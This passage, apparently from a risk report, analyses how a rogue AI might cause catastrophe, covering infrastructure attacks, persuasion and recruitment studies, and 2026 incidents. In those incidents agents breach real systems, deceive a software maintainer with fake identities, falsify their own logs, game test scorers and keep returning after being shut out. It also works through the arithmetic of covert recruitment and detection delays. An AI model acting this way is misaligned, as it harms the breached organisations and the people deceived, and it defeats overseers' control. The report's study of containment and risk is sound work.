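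But the engineers can disconnect a site from the network and run it by hand, after which the AI's skill at hacking is no use there. This is why the paper's proposal for analogue resilience is important. It works equally well against a mediocre attacker and a brilliant one, provided that the equipment can run without its computers and the company has enough staff who know how to run it that way.

Manual operation can't help if the equipment is broken. Some specialised machinery takes many months to replace, and a country that lost a lot of it at once might face an outage that kills millions. To cause this, though, an AI would have to get through the third and fourth stages at many sites before the damage at the first few led the rest to disconnect. Nobody has published a test of anything like this. Cooling Tower is a single simulated site, and the best model failed there more often than it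 succeeded.

A rogue AI that disabled critical infrastructure might cut off its own electricity, so an AI that wanted to survive would have a reason not to try. An attack that did less direct harm could still end in catastrophe if a government mistakenly treated it as an act of war, as some players in RAND's exercise were ready to do.

Even an ordinary cyberattack can break into computers without stopping essential services. In November 2026, a cyberattack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister said it appeared to have been enabled by AI, though the investigation had not finished. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that regular benefit and pension payments continued as normal, while CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that some of the online services were still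 offline a week later.

### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can use AI too. AISI spent two weeks using advanced models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure the world's most important software. The article also reports sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet no cyber catastrophe followed its launch. This is some evidence that defences and safeguards are holding, but it is weaker evidence about a rogue copy, which would run without the safeguards.

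Defenders have an advantage because they can examine their own source code, test their own systems openly, and get new models from developers before anyone else. How long this head start lasts depends partly on how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best closed models. AISI measured this gap at 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks in 2025, and found in 2026 that it had narrowed. The NCSC's Haigh estimates it at 4 to 6 months, and expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027.

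A software company can fix a flaw and send out the repair within that time, but a power company may not be able to, because installing an update can mean stopping equipment that people depend on. Some old systems can't accept updates at all. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that the energy sector has many old systems that weren't designed to connect to the internet.

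In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Its estimate three months earlier had been 8 months, and the newest models later exceeded both trends. AISI warns that the trend is not a fixed law. If the 4.7-month doubling continued, task length would grow about 34-fold in the two years a utility might take to replace an old control system, compared with eightfold at the 8-month rate.

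Better AI can help a utility find its weak points, but it can't replace vulnerable equipment or train a crew to run a substation by hand. That work takes money and staff, and utilities have to do it before an attack.

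## Experiments on persuading and recruiting people

A rogue AI could carry out much of a cyberattack by itself, but the other routes to catastrophe require people to do part of the work. Someone has to do the laboratory work for a biological weapon, and officials have to decide to launch a nuclear attack. Even a cyberattack might achieve more with help from an employee who can walk into a control room.

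People can also let an AI use their legal identity. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises legal personhood for an AI that hires workers, so the AI would need someone else's name on a lease or a laboratory's order form. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an AI that hires people through online labour platforms gains all human physical abilities, such as driving and moving objects. This slightly overstates the case, because the AI gains only what those people know how to do and will agree to do.

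What they will agree to depends on what they believe and why they are helping.

| Helper | What an AI could ask for | What is likely to end the help |
|---|---|---|
| Paid and unaware | Ordinary errands that look harmless | A job looks illegal, or several jobs together suggest a purpose |
| Deceived | More unusual or skilled work that fits a false story | The facts stop fitting the story, or a colleague asks questions |
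| Coerced | Things the helper knows are wrong, such as misusing their access at work | Going to the police starts to seem safer than obeying |
| Willing | Anything the helper is able to do | The helper loses their nerve or learns more about the aim |

An AI could hide its purpose, as Aum Shinrikyo probably did from many of its members, by giving each person a small piece of the work. But someone has to put the pieces together, and that person is likely to understand what they are for. Skilled people are the most useful helpers and also the hardest to deceive. Coerced helpers have strong reasons to do the work badly, and an AI might not notice from a distance. Willing helpers could do the most, but the AI would have to reveal some of its aims to find them.

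### AI against debate champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how persuasive AI is. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which AI models and human persuaders held 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were chatting with an AI or a human. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

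The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the top performers in most groups could win up to £1,000. One group was 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

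| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and the number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. People were also poor at telling when their partner had made things up.

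The slowed-down AI still tied with some of the best debaters in the world. That result may matter as much as the lead for a rogue AI, because an AI can hold thousands of conversations at once.

### From a donation to a crime

In the fourth experiment, people talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence the canvassers added. Some of the AI's lead came from larger gifts, and the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. That share is the more relevant measure for recruitment, because agreeing to help with a crime is more like deciding whether to give than deciding how much.

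Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested a slightly more demanding act, signing a real petition with a name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one and 19.7 points more likely in the other.

The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Among eight strategies in the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change their opinions and the worst way to get them to sign. So an AI's success against debate champions is weak evidence that it could get people to act. The effect on signing was mostly among people who already supported the cause. If that holds for more serious acts, an AI would find it easier to mobilise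 people who already share its apparent aim than to persuade people to act against their own values. Few people want millions to die, but more might support a cause that an AI used as cover.

Signing a petition is legal and takes a minute. Nobody could ethically run the same experiment with a serious crime, so we have to guess how the results would carry over. A gain of 20 percentage points clearly wouldn't carry over, since it would mean that a short chat could turn one person in five into an accomplice. It is more plausible that the ratio of the AI's success rate to a human's would stay the same. If one person in 100,000 would agree to help a human recruiter, an AI that was three times as persuasive might recruit three in 100,000.

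These averages may not be the most important measure, because a rogue AI would need to persuade only the few people who are easiest to recruit. Neither set of experiments was designed to find those people.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. A plot that lasted for months would therefore need continued contact. An AI could easily keep talking, but the researchers don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

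### People who became attached to a chatbot

Some people have talked to a chatbot for weeks or months outside any experiment, and a few cases ended terribly. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, began using Google's Gemini in August 2025 for writing, shopping and travel plans. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit alleges Google chatbot was behind a user’s delusions and death* (2026), his family alleges that the chatbot talked to him as if they were in love and convinced him that he had to free it from captivity.

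The family says that in September he followed the chatbot's directions to an area near Miami International Airport, armed with knives, to intercept a truck and destroy it along with any witnesses. According to Legal Newsline's *Lawsuit*, the family claims that the attack didn't happen only because the truck never appeared, and that the chatbot then sent him on further missions, which also failed. He died by suicide on 2 October 2025. The family sued Google on 4 March 2026, according to NDTV's *Google Gemini 'Coached' Florida Man Into Suicide*. Google replied that Gemini had made clear that it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

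If the allegations are true, a chatbot brought someone close to mass violence within about two months, apparently without any plan of its own. The truck was fictional, but an AI that was trying to cause harm would presumably choose a real target.

However, a man who had lost touch with reality would have been a poor helper for anything that took skill or patience. The conversations also left a record. Black Enterprise's *Lawsuit Blames Google’s Gemini For Guiding Man In Failed ‘Mass Casualty’ Plot* reports that his account was flagged 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, though Google never cut it off. A rogue AI running on its own servers would have no company checking its conversations.

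NDTV also describes the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology manager in Connecticut with a history of mental instability. In August 2025, he killed his mother and himself after months of conversations in which ChatGPT encouraged his belief that she might be spying on him. The case is weaker evidence about recruitment, because the chatbot reportedly reinforced his delusions but is not said to have told him to kill anyone.

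### AI agents that hire people

AIs can also recruit people by hiring them, which requires no emotional attachment. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can pay people to do physical tasks, opened in February 2026. One of its first jobs offered $100 for holding up a sign that said an AI had paid for it. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described the site as probably a gimmick. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, though some may be inactive.

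*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 jobs publicly listed on 20 February. About a third (99) had come through software connections instead of the ordinary web page. People can use these connections too, so this doesn't prove that an AI posted the jobs. But the site labelled all 99 as coming from humans, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether an AI had posted them. The median job paid $25 and attracted 29 applications.

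Some of the jobs were for fraud or impersonation. Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of people misusing the site, but only suggestive evidence of AI agents going beyond what their owners wanted. Seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 of the jobs with one false alarm, but the site used no such rules at the time.

Humans staged several of the best-known cases of AIs hiring people. In March 2026, an AI agent supposedly hired a man in Mexico to release a captured lobster into the sea. Antena 3's *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni* reports that human operators supervised the whole process and had to pass on information from images and videos. The man said he hadn't received any money after two days of work.

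Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, went further by giving an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna offered some people work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes, and didn't always say it was an AI unless they asked. Fortune (2026) reports that another of the company's agents recruited a barista for a café in much the same way.

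Ordinary people will evidently take a job from an AI, sometimes without knowing it. But Andon Labs supplied the money and the lease and is the workers' legal employer, and a rogue AI would have to arrange all of this itself.

Luna was also a poor manager. It forgot its own attendance policy while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and it recommended firing the worker only after the company told it to look up the policy. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for a shopfront in California. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may manage people better.

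A more minor case seems to have involved less human direction. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks* reports that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. People had given the agent its role, but it appears to have decided for itself to hire someone. None of these agents hired anyone for a serious crime on its own initiative.

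### How reach and exposure grow together

An AI could contact a huge number of people to recruit knowing accomplices, but each message would risk exposing it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one person in 100,000 would knowingly help with a serious crime, and that one in ten of those approached would report the contact.

| People approached | Chance of finding at least one willing helper | Expected number of reports |
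|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% | 100,000 |

The AI can be almost sure of finding someone if it contacts enough people, but it should expect 10,000 reports for every helper. If h is the share of people who would help and r is the share who would report, and nobody does both, the chance of finding a helper before the first report is

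h / (h + r)

which here is about 1 in 10,000. The number of people approached doesn't appear in the formula, so greater reach doesn't improve these odds. Being three times as persuasive would raise them to only about 3 in 10,000.

The AI would have a better chance if it approached people who already sympathised with its apparent aim. If one in 1,000 of them would help and one in ten would still report it, its chance of finding a helper before being reported would be about 1%.

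But reports matter only if someone acts on them. Many people would take the message for a scam, and so might the police. If only one report in 1,000 led to an investigation, the chance of finding a helper before the first investigation would be about 9%, even at the original rate of one helper in 100,000. Platforms and police forces that pooled their reports could therefore make recruitment much riskier for the AI, even if people were no harder to persuade.

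This arithmetic mostly doesn't apply to unaware helpers, because someone who collects a parcel for $25 has nothing to report. They are therefore the easiest helpers to recruit, but the AI would still need someone to do the work that reveals the purpose.

### Leaks, payments and scarce skills

The risk of exposure continues after recruitment. Suppose each knowing helper has a 1% chance every month of confessing, boasting to a friend or getting caught. The chance of keeping the secret for a year would then be 89% with one helper, 55% with five and 9% with twenty.

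Secrets can last longer than this suggests. Aum and the Soviet Union both hid their weapons programmes for years. But Aum's inner circle shared a faith and a leader, and Soviet scientists feared a powerful state. Strangers an AI recruited online would have much weaker reasons to stay loyal, although Gavalas's case suggests that an AI might inspire devotion in a few of them.

Payments also leave a trail, because banks and hiring platforms keep records and many cryptocurrency transactions are public. Investigators who identified one helper might be able to trace the money to others. If the AI paid with stolen funds, somebody would already be looking for the money. But tracing can take months, and an AI that needed a helper for only a week might finish first. The records would then help identify the people involved only after the harm was done.

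Skill may be the tightest limit, at least for biology. Suppose one person in 10,000, or about 800,000 people worldwide, has the necessary laboratory experience. If they were as likely to help as anyone else, only eight would be willing. To find all eight, the AI would have to approach everyone in the group, and at the earlier reporting rate, 80,000 would report it. Specialists might report it more often, since they would better understand what it was asking for.

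The AI could instead settle for a willing novice and supply the knowledge itself, though few novices in the mid-2025 laboratory trial completed the core tasks even with an AI's help. It could also trick a specialist into thinking the work was legitimate, but it would have to keep deceiving someone trained to notice when an experiment makes no sense.

Contacting many people to find a willing one doesn't help an AI that needs a particular person, as it would if only a president could order a launch or only a few engineers knew how to override a plant's controls. The persuasion experiments are a poor guide to how such people would respond, because the participants were volunteers who had little to lose by changing their minds. A president or an engineer would know how much was at stake and could ask a colleague before acting.

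## What AI agents did outside their authorised limits in 2026

The persuasion experiments and simulated cyberattacks took place under conditions that researchers chose. In 2026, AI agents also broke into real computers and tried to deceive real people, although nobody had asked them to. They were all working on tasks people had set them, mostly tests of hacking skill.

Each incident raises two separate questions. The first is whether AI is becoming uncontainable, which depends on what happens when people try to stop an agent. The second is whether a narrow capability gave the agent leverage, which depends on how much harm it could have done before people intervened.

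### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to training runs in May and June. Agents discovered they could leave notes for one another in a service they used to install software, and also found a way onto the internet. By 4 July, their activity had crashed the service. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing the notes. Testing then resumed, and on 8 July an agent that couldn't solve its task started a new message board.

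*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what followed. The three investigated on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent coordinated much of the work, and some put their own tasks at risk to get information for the others. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

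The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they had read a paper about the test and expected the scorer to check their methods too. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and took credentials for other systems. The blogger Dubach, summarising the company's timeline, writes that the agents entered its main systems on 11 July and that the company cut them off on 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. By then the agents had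 turned back to OpenAI's network, where they gained administrator access to a group of research computers. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests.

This is little evidence that the agents could not be contained. They ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them once it knew about them, and its account mentions no agent copying the model elsewhere. But OpenAI took 11 days to notice the new message board, which the agents had set up on the day the company finished its repairs. Until someone recognised what the agents were doing, a failed attempt was unlikely to get them stopped for good, so q in the earlier formula was low.

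The attack is better evidence of hacking skill, since the agents found and used previously unknown flaws at two technology companies. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. However, the agents also shared the false belief about the scorer that led them to Hugging Face. The damage was to data and access, and no agent tried to disable anything people need to survive.

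Some agents refused to take part. One wrote in its reasoning that the others were "clearly unethical" and left. Some of those who refused took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Shulman's takeover scenario assumes that no AI will report the others. OpenAI's examples give that assumption some support, because they include agents that objected to the attack but none that alerted a human.

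### Three organisations that Anthropic's models breached

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had to find a flag in a fictional company's network. They were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the connection open.

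In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. It took credentials and accessed several hundred rows of a live database. In each run, it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued.

Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious program on a public software registry. The program was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real machines. One of them belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

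Anthropic found the incidents on 24 July, although the earliest dated from April. It told the organisations three days later, and the two it reached had not noticed anything. The registry's security systems had already removed the malicious program.

Anthropic saw no deliberate attempt to escape, so none of this suggests an uncontainable AI. But Mythos 5 got around a lack of money, which matters for an AI that would have to support itself. It needed an email account to publish its program, and thought it needed a phone number to open one. It tried several ways of getting the small sum a number would cost, and all of them failed. It then found an email provider that didn't ask for a number.

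The models used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, so the breaches are weaker evidence of exceptional hacking skill than the Hugging Face attack. The 15 machines are more relevant to narrow leverage, because Mythos 5 didn't know the security company existed, and an attack through shared software can reach victims the attacker never chose. A contagious disease can also do this, but this program didn't spread from machine to machine as a disease spreads between people.

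Early in its reasoning, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the program on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. This is worrying because a model that makes this mistake can do real harm while treating its actions as harmless.

### Pressure on a software maintainer

AISI, the British institute that ran the simulated attacks described earlier, also had an incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

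In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In Anthropic's review, the rate across all models was about one run in 23,500. The tasks and access differed, so the two rates can't be compared as measures of how the models normally behave, but they show how much test conditions can matter.

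In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also left messages inviting other agents to cooperate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

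AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Within about an hour, the team had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI found no resulting harm. None of the agents tried to break out of its secure test environment, which makes this the most reassuring of the incidents in terms of containment.

The attempt is more relevant to recruiting people. In the persuasion experiments, debate champions and canvassers competed with an AI that researchers had told to persuade people. This agent tried to deceive someone without being told to, because it expected that person's approval to help it finish a task. It failed against a person who knew the subject and whose job included checking strangers' work. This is only one case, and AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several of the others too.

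The task may have encouraged this behaviour. In some runs, faulty instructions made it appear that the agent could succeed only by exceeding the intended limits. But other agents behaved in the same way when they had everything they needed. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher would never have accepted.

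### The Medicare portal

An agent can start hacking even when it isn't taking a hacking test. In June, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, describes what the agent did on 19 June. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server.

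OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or kept its access. The company had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed a public inbox for security tips, where staff first looked at the message the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would also investigate why its own systems had missed the breach.

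The incident is evidence against the idea that agents attack real systems only because testers have told them to attack something. It provides little evidence about containment, because the agent had no lasting control of the portal. Access to a statistics server also gave it no power to hurt many people.

### Pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI responded to the summer's events by pausing some of its work. In August, it stopped reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for success, on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested new safeguards. It announced another pause in September.

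A company that can pause its models has evidently kept control of them, so the pauses count against the idea that these systems were already uncontainable. However, the pauses would not have stopped a copy running somewhere else. They also don't show whether an AI could cause great harm through one narrow capability, because a company might pause its models over behaviour it doesn't understand even if that behaviour has done little damage.

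### Disclosures from October onwards

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more incidents. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that many of them involved government websites, and that in two cases models obtained data without paying the usual charge.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and used the tip form to claim that it might have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive but had not ruled out forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator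 received it. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it trusts its monitoring.

Of these incidents, this one came closest to feeding false information to an authority, which is one route to a nuclear catastrophe. The resemblance is slight, because anyone can fill in a public tip form and officials expect many tips to be false.

On 20 October, the research company Trajectory Labs told about 40 agents to get the official answers to problems that didn't exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics test belonging to the research organisation Epoch AI. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), relaying a report by BleepingComputer, describes how the agents probed Epoch AI's live website for administrators' login details and private records, some of them posing as staff. Trajectory Labs identified the agents as Google's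 Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

Epoch AI noticed the activity and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. Over three hours, the agents sent 487 messages and made 36,411 requests to a test address Epoch AI had prepared. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognised that it was a copy and returned to the real one. After losing direct access, they looked for other routes.

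The agents' persistence is the most relevant finding for containment, because they came back after people had tried to keep them out. But they had repeatedly been instructed never to stop or give up. The experiment is good evidence that such instructions are dangerous, but we can't infer much from it about how agents behave without them. It also doesn't show that one narrow capability can give agents outsized power, since even complete success would have given them only private records and control of a website.

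### The delay before anyone noticed

For five of these incidents, the published dates show roughly how long the people running the agents took to find out.

| Incident | Assigned task | Known harm | Time before the people running the agents noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hacking test | Private data and credentials taken | 11 days from the start of the new message board |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Hacking tests | Credentials and database access taken; malicious program ran on 15 machines | About three months or more for the earliest |
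| AISI's hacking challenge | Hacking test | None found | 3 days |
| Medicare portal | Research on medical spending | Non-public files read | Up to 54 days |
| Philadelphia police | Invented tasks on web pages | A false tip, caught as spam | About two months |

Stopping the agents was quick by comparison. AISI needed about an hour, and some of the other runs had ended long before anyone looked at them. The agents always ran on computers that their developers or testers owned or could switch off. Nobody had to remove a determined AI from machines it had chosen itself, so these cases don't show whether such an AI could be contained.

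The delays still matter because they would have given an agent between three days and three months to try to leave its developer's computers.

### Whether an agent could survive elsewhere

AISI has tested some of the skills an AI would need to copy itself to other computers without permission. Success rates on these self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but AISI judged at the time that the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

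The two findings are compatible, because completing one task is much easier than completing the whole project. If an escape took four independent stages and a model had a 60% chance of passing each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. It would then have to keep control of its new computers while people looked for it.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News (2026) that an AI takeover of the internet would seem more realistic if models could replicate themselves on other systems. He considers this completely unrealistic at present because the best models need huge data centres, so few places could host them. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, thinks an AI could rent computing power from a cloud company, perhaps without the company knowing what it was hosting.

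Thickstun's point is strongest for the largest models and weaker for smaller ones. Anthropic now treats even its most capable small model as possibly able to help with known biological weapons. Aguirre's scenario requires money, which Mythos 5 failed to get when it needed a phone number. A model could get money in other ways, such as theft, but somebody would have to overlook both the theft and the unusual customer.

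METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented dozens of earlier incidents at the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The report judged that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them robust.

### A forecast and its critics

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He pointed to the attack on Hugging Face and suggested that a network of AI bots could cause billions of dollars in damage, or more if AI became more powerful without guardrails.

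Even if Amodei is right, billions of dollars is well below the roughly $690 billion that Stix and colleagues' scale equates with ten million deaths. A swarm that controlled a large part of the internet could disrupt hospitals and banks, but to kill that many people through a power grid, it would still have to understand the grid's equipment and keep it out of action. Amodei's forecast is therefore mainly about containment.

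Other experts are less alarmed by the same events. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the Hugging Face attack an example of negligence. Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University, says the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in test environments with extremely lax security. He thinks they communicated because training had rewarded them for it.

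The evidence of negligence is considerable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of its teams had seen the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. OpenAI had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but didn't run it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. Anthropic likewise describes its own three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

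Negligence allowed the agents to attack Hugging Face, but it doesn't explain why they did. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and then continued. Others researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

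Misra's explanation doesn't really conflict with this. OpenAI found that complicated cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced some of the cheating. If agents break into other companies because of how developers train them, the cause is ordinary but could affect every model trained in a similar way. The damage didn't depend on a hostile purpose. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent that broke into his company "wasn't trying to break things".

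### Evidence that could separate the two readings

If lax security is the main problem, agents should rarely try to break out of well-isolated tests that set clear limits and offer an acceptable way to give up. If the problem comes from training, they should keep trying even when they fail. Companies could learn more by counting attempts than by counting breaches, because better isolation would reduce breaches in either case.

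OpenAI found in an experiment that giving its models the instructions and controls that ChatGPT uses could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. This strongly supports the sceptics' view that the setup matters. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so even a low rate may be too high. If, for example, 5% of 20,000 agents would start an attack without the controls and 0.05% with them, the controls would reduce the number of such agents from 1,000 to 10. Ten may still be enough to cause harm, since the board that about 1,200 agents came to use began with a message from one agent.

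A clean test would also remove the pressure to succeed by any means. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Researchers could give agents the same impossible tasks and reward them for reporting the problem. A near disappearance of the attacks would favour Misra.

It would also help to know what agents do after a task ends, because an agent pursuing only a good score has no reason to keep stolen credentials once it has that score. The Hugging Face evidence is ambiguous on this point. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access for the group, apparently because that access might be useful later. This resembles the early stages of a takeover, but the group's purpose was still to pass the test.

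Amodei's forecast depends on whether agents can outlast people who are trying to remove them, which neither kind of experiment measures. Researchers could study this on a closed network by letting agents spread between machines while a separate team tried to remove them. If the team repeatedly succeeded, with current models and realistic resources, that would count against the forecast. Waiting is a poorer test because, if nothing has happened by September 2027, Amodei may have been wrong, or companies may have prevented it by acting on warnings like his.

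### Gaps in the public record

Most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from the companies whose agents caused them. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research had unusual access to OpenAI's records, including about 1,300 transcripts. But they spent only six days on site, relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the data, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. They report that, except where noted, the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

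OpenAI also asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excluded the training runs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. A commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued that a neutral body should have the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get, with full editorial independence. Wijk and colleagues knew that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They acknowledge that this influenced some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

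The number of incidents is uncertain too. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic may have to investigate tens of thousands of breaches by their agents. The well-known cases may be the worst of these, or just the ones that affected someone the companies had to tell.

Most of the cases come from tests with weaker safeguards than the public models have, so they probably overstate how often an ordinary customer's agent would exceed its authorised limits. But they may understate what happens inside AI companies, where staff run huge numbers of agents under similar conditions.

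No rogue agent is known to have caused mass harm, and none of these accounts includes a death. This is only weak evidence about an AI trying to kill people, because these agents were looking for test answers and medical statistics. The record also over-represents clumsy agents, because an agent that hid its traces well enough would not appear in it.
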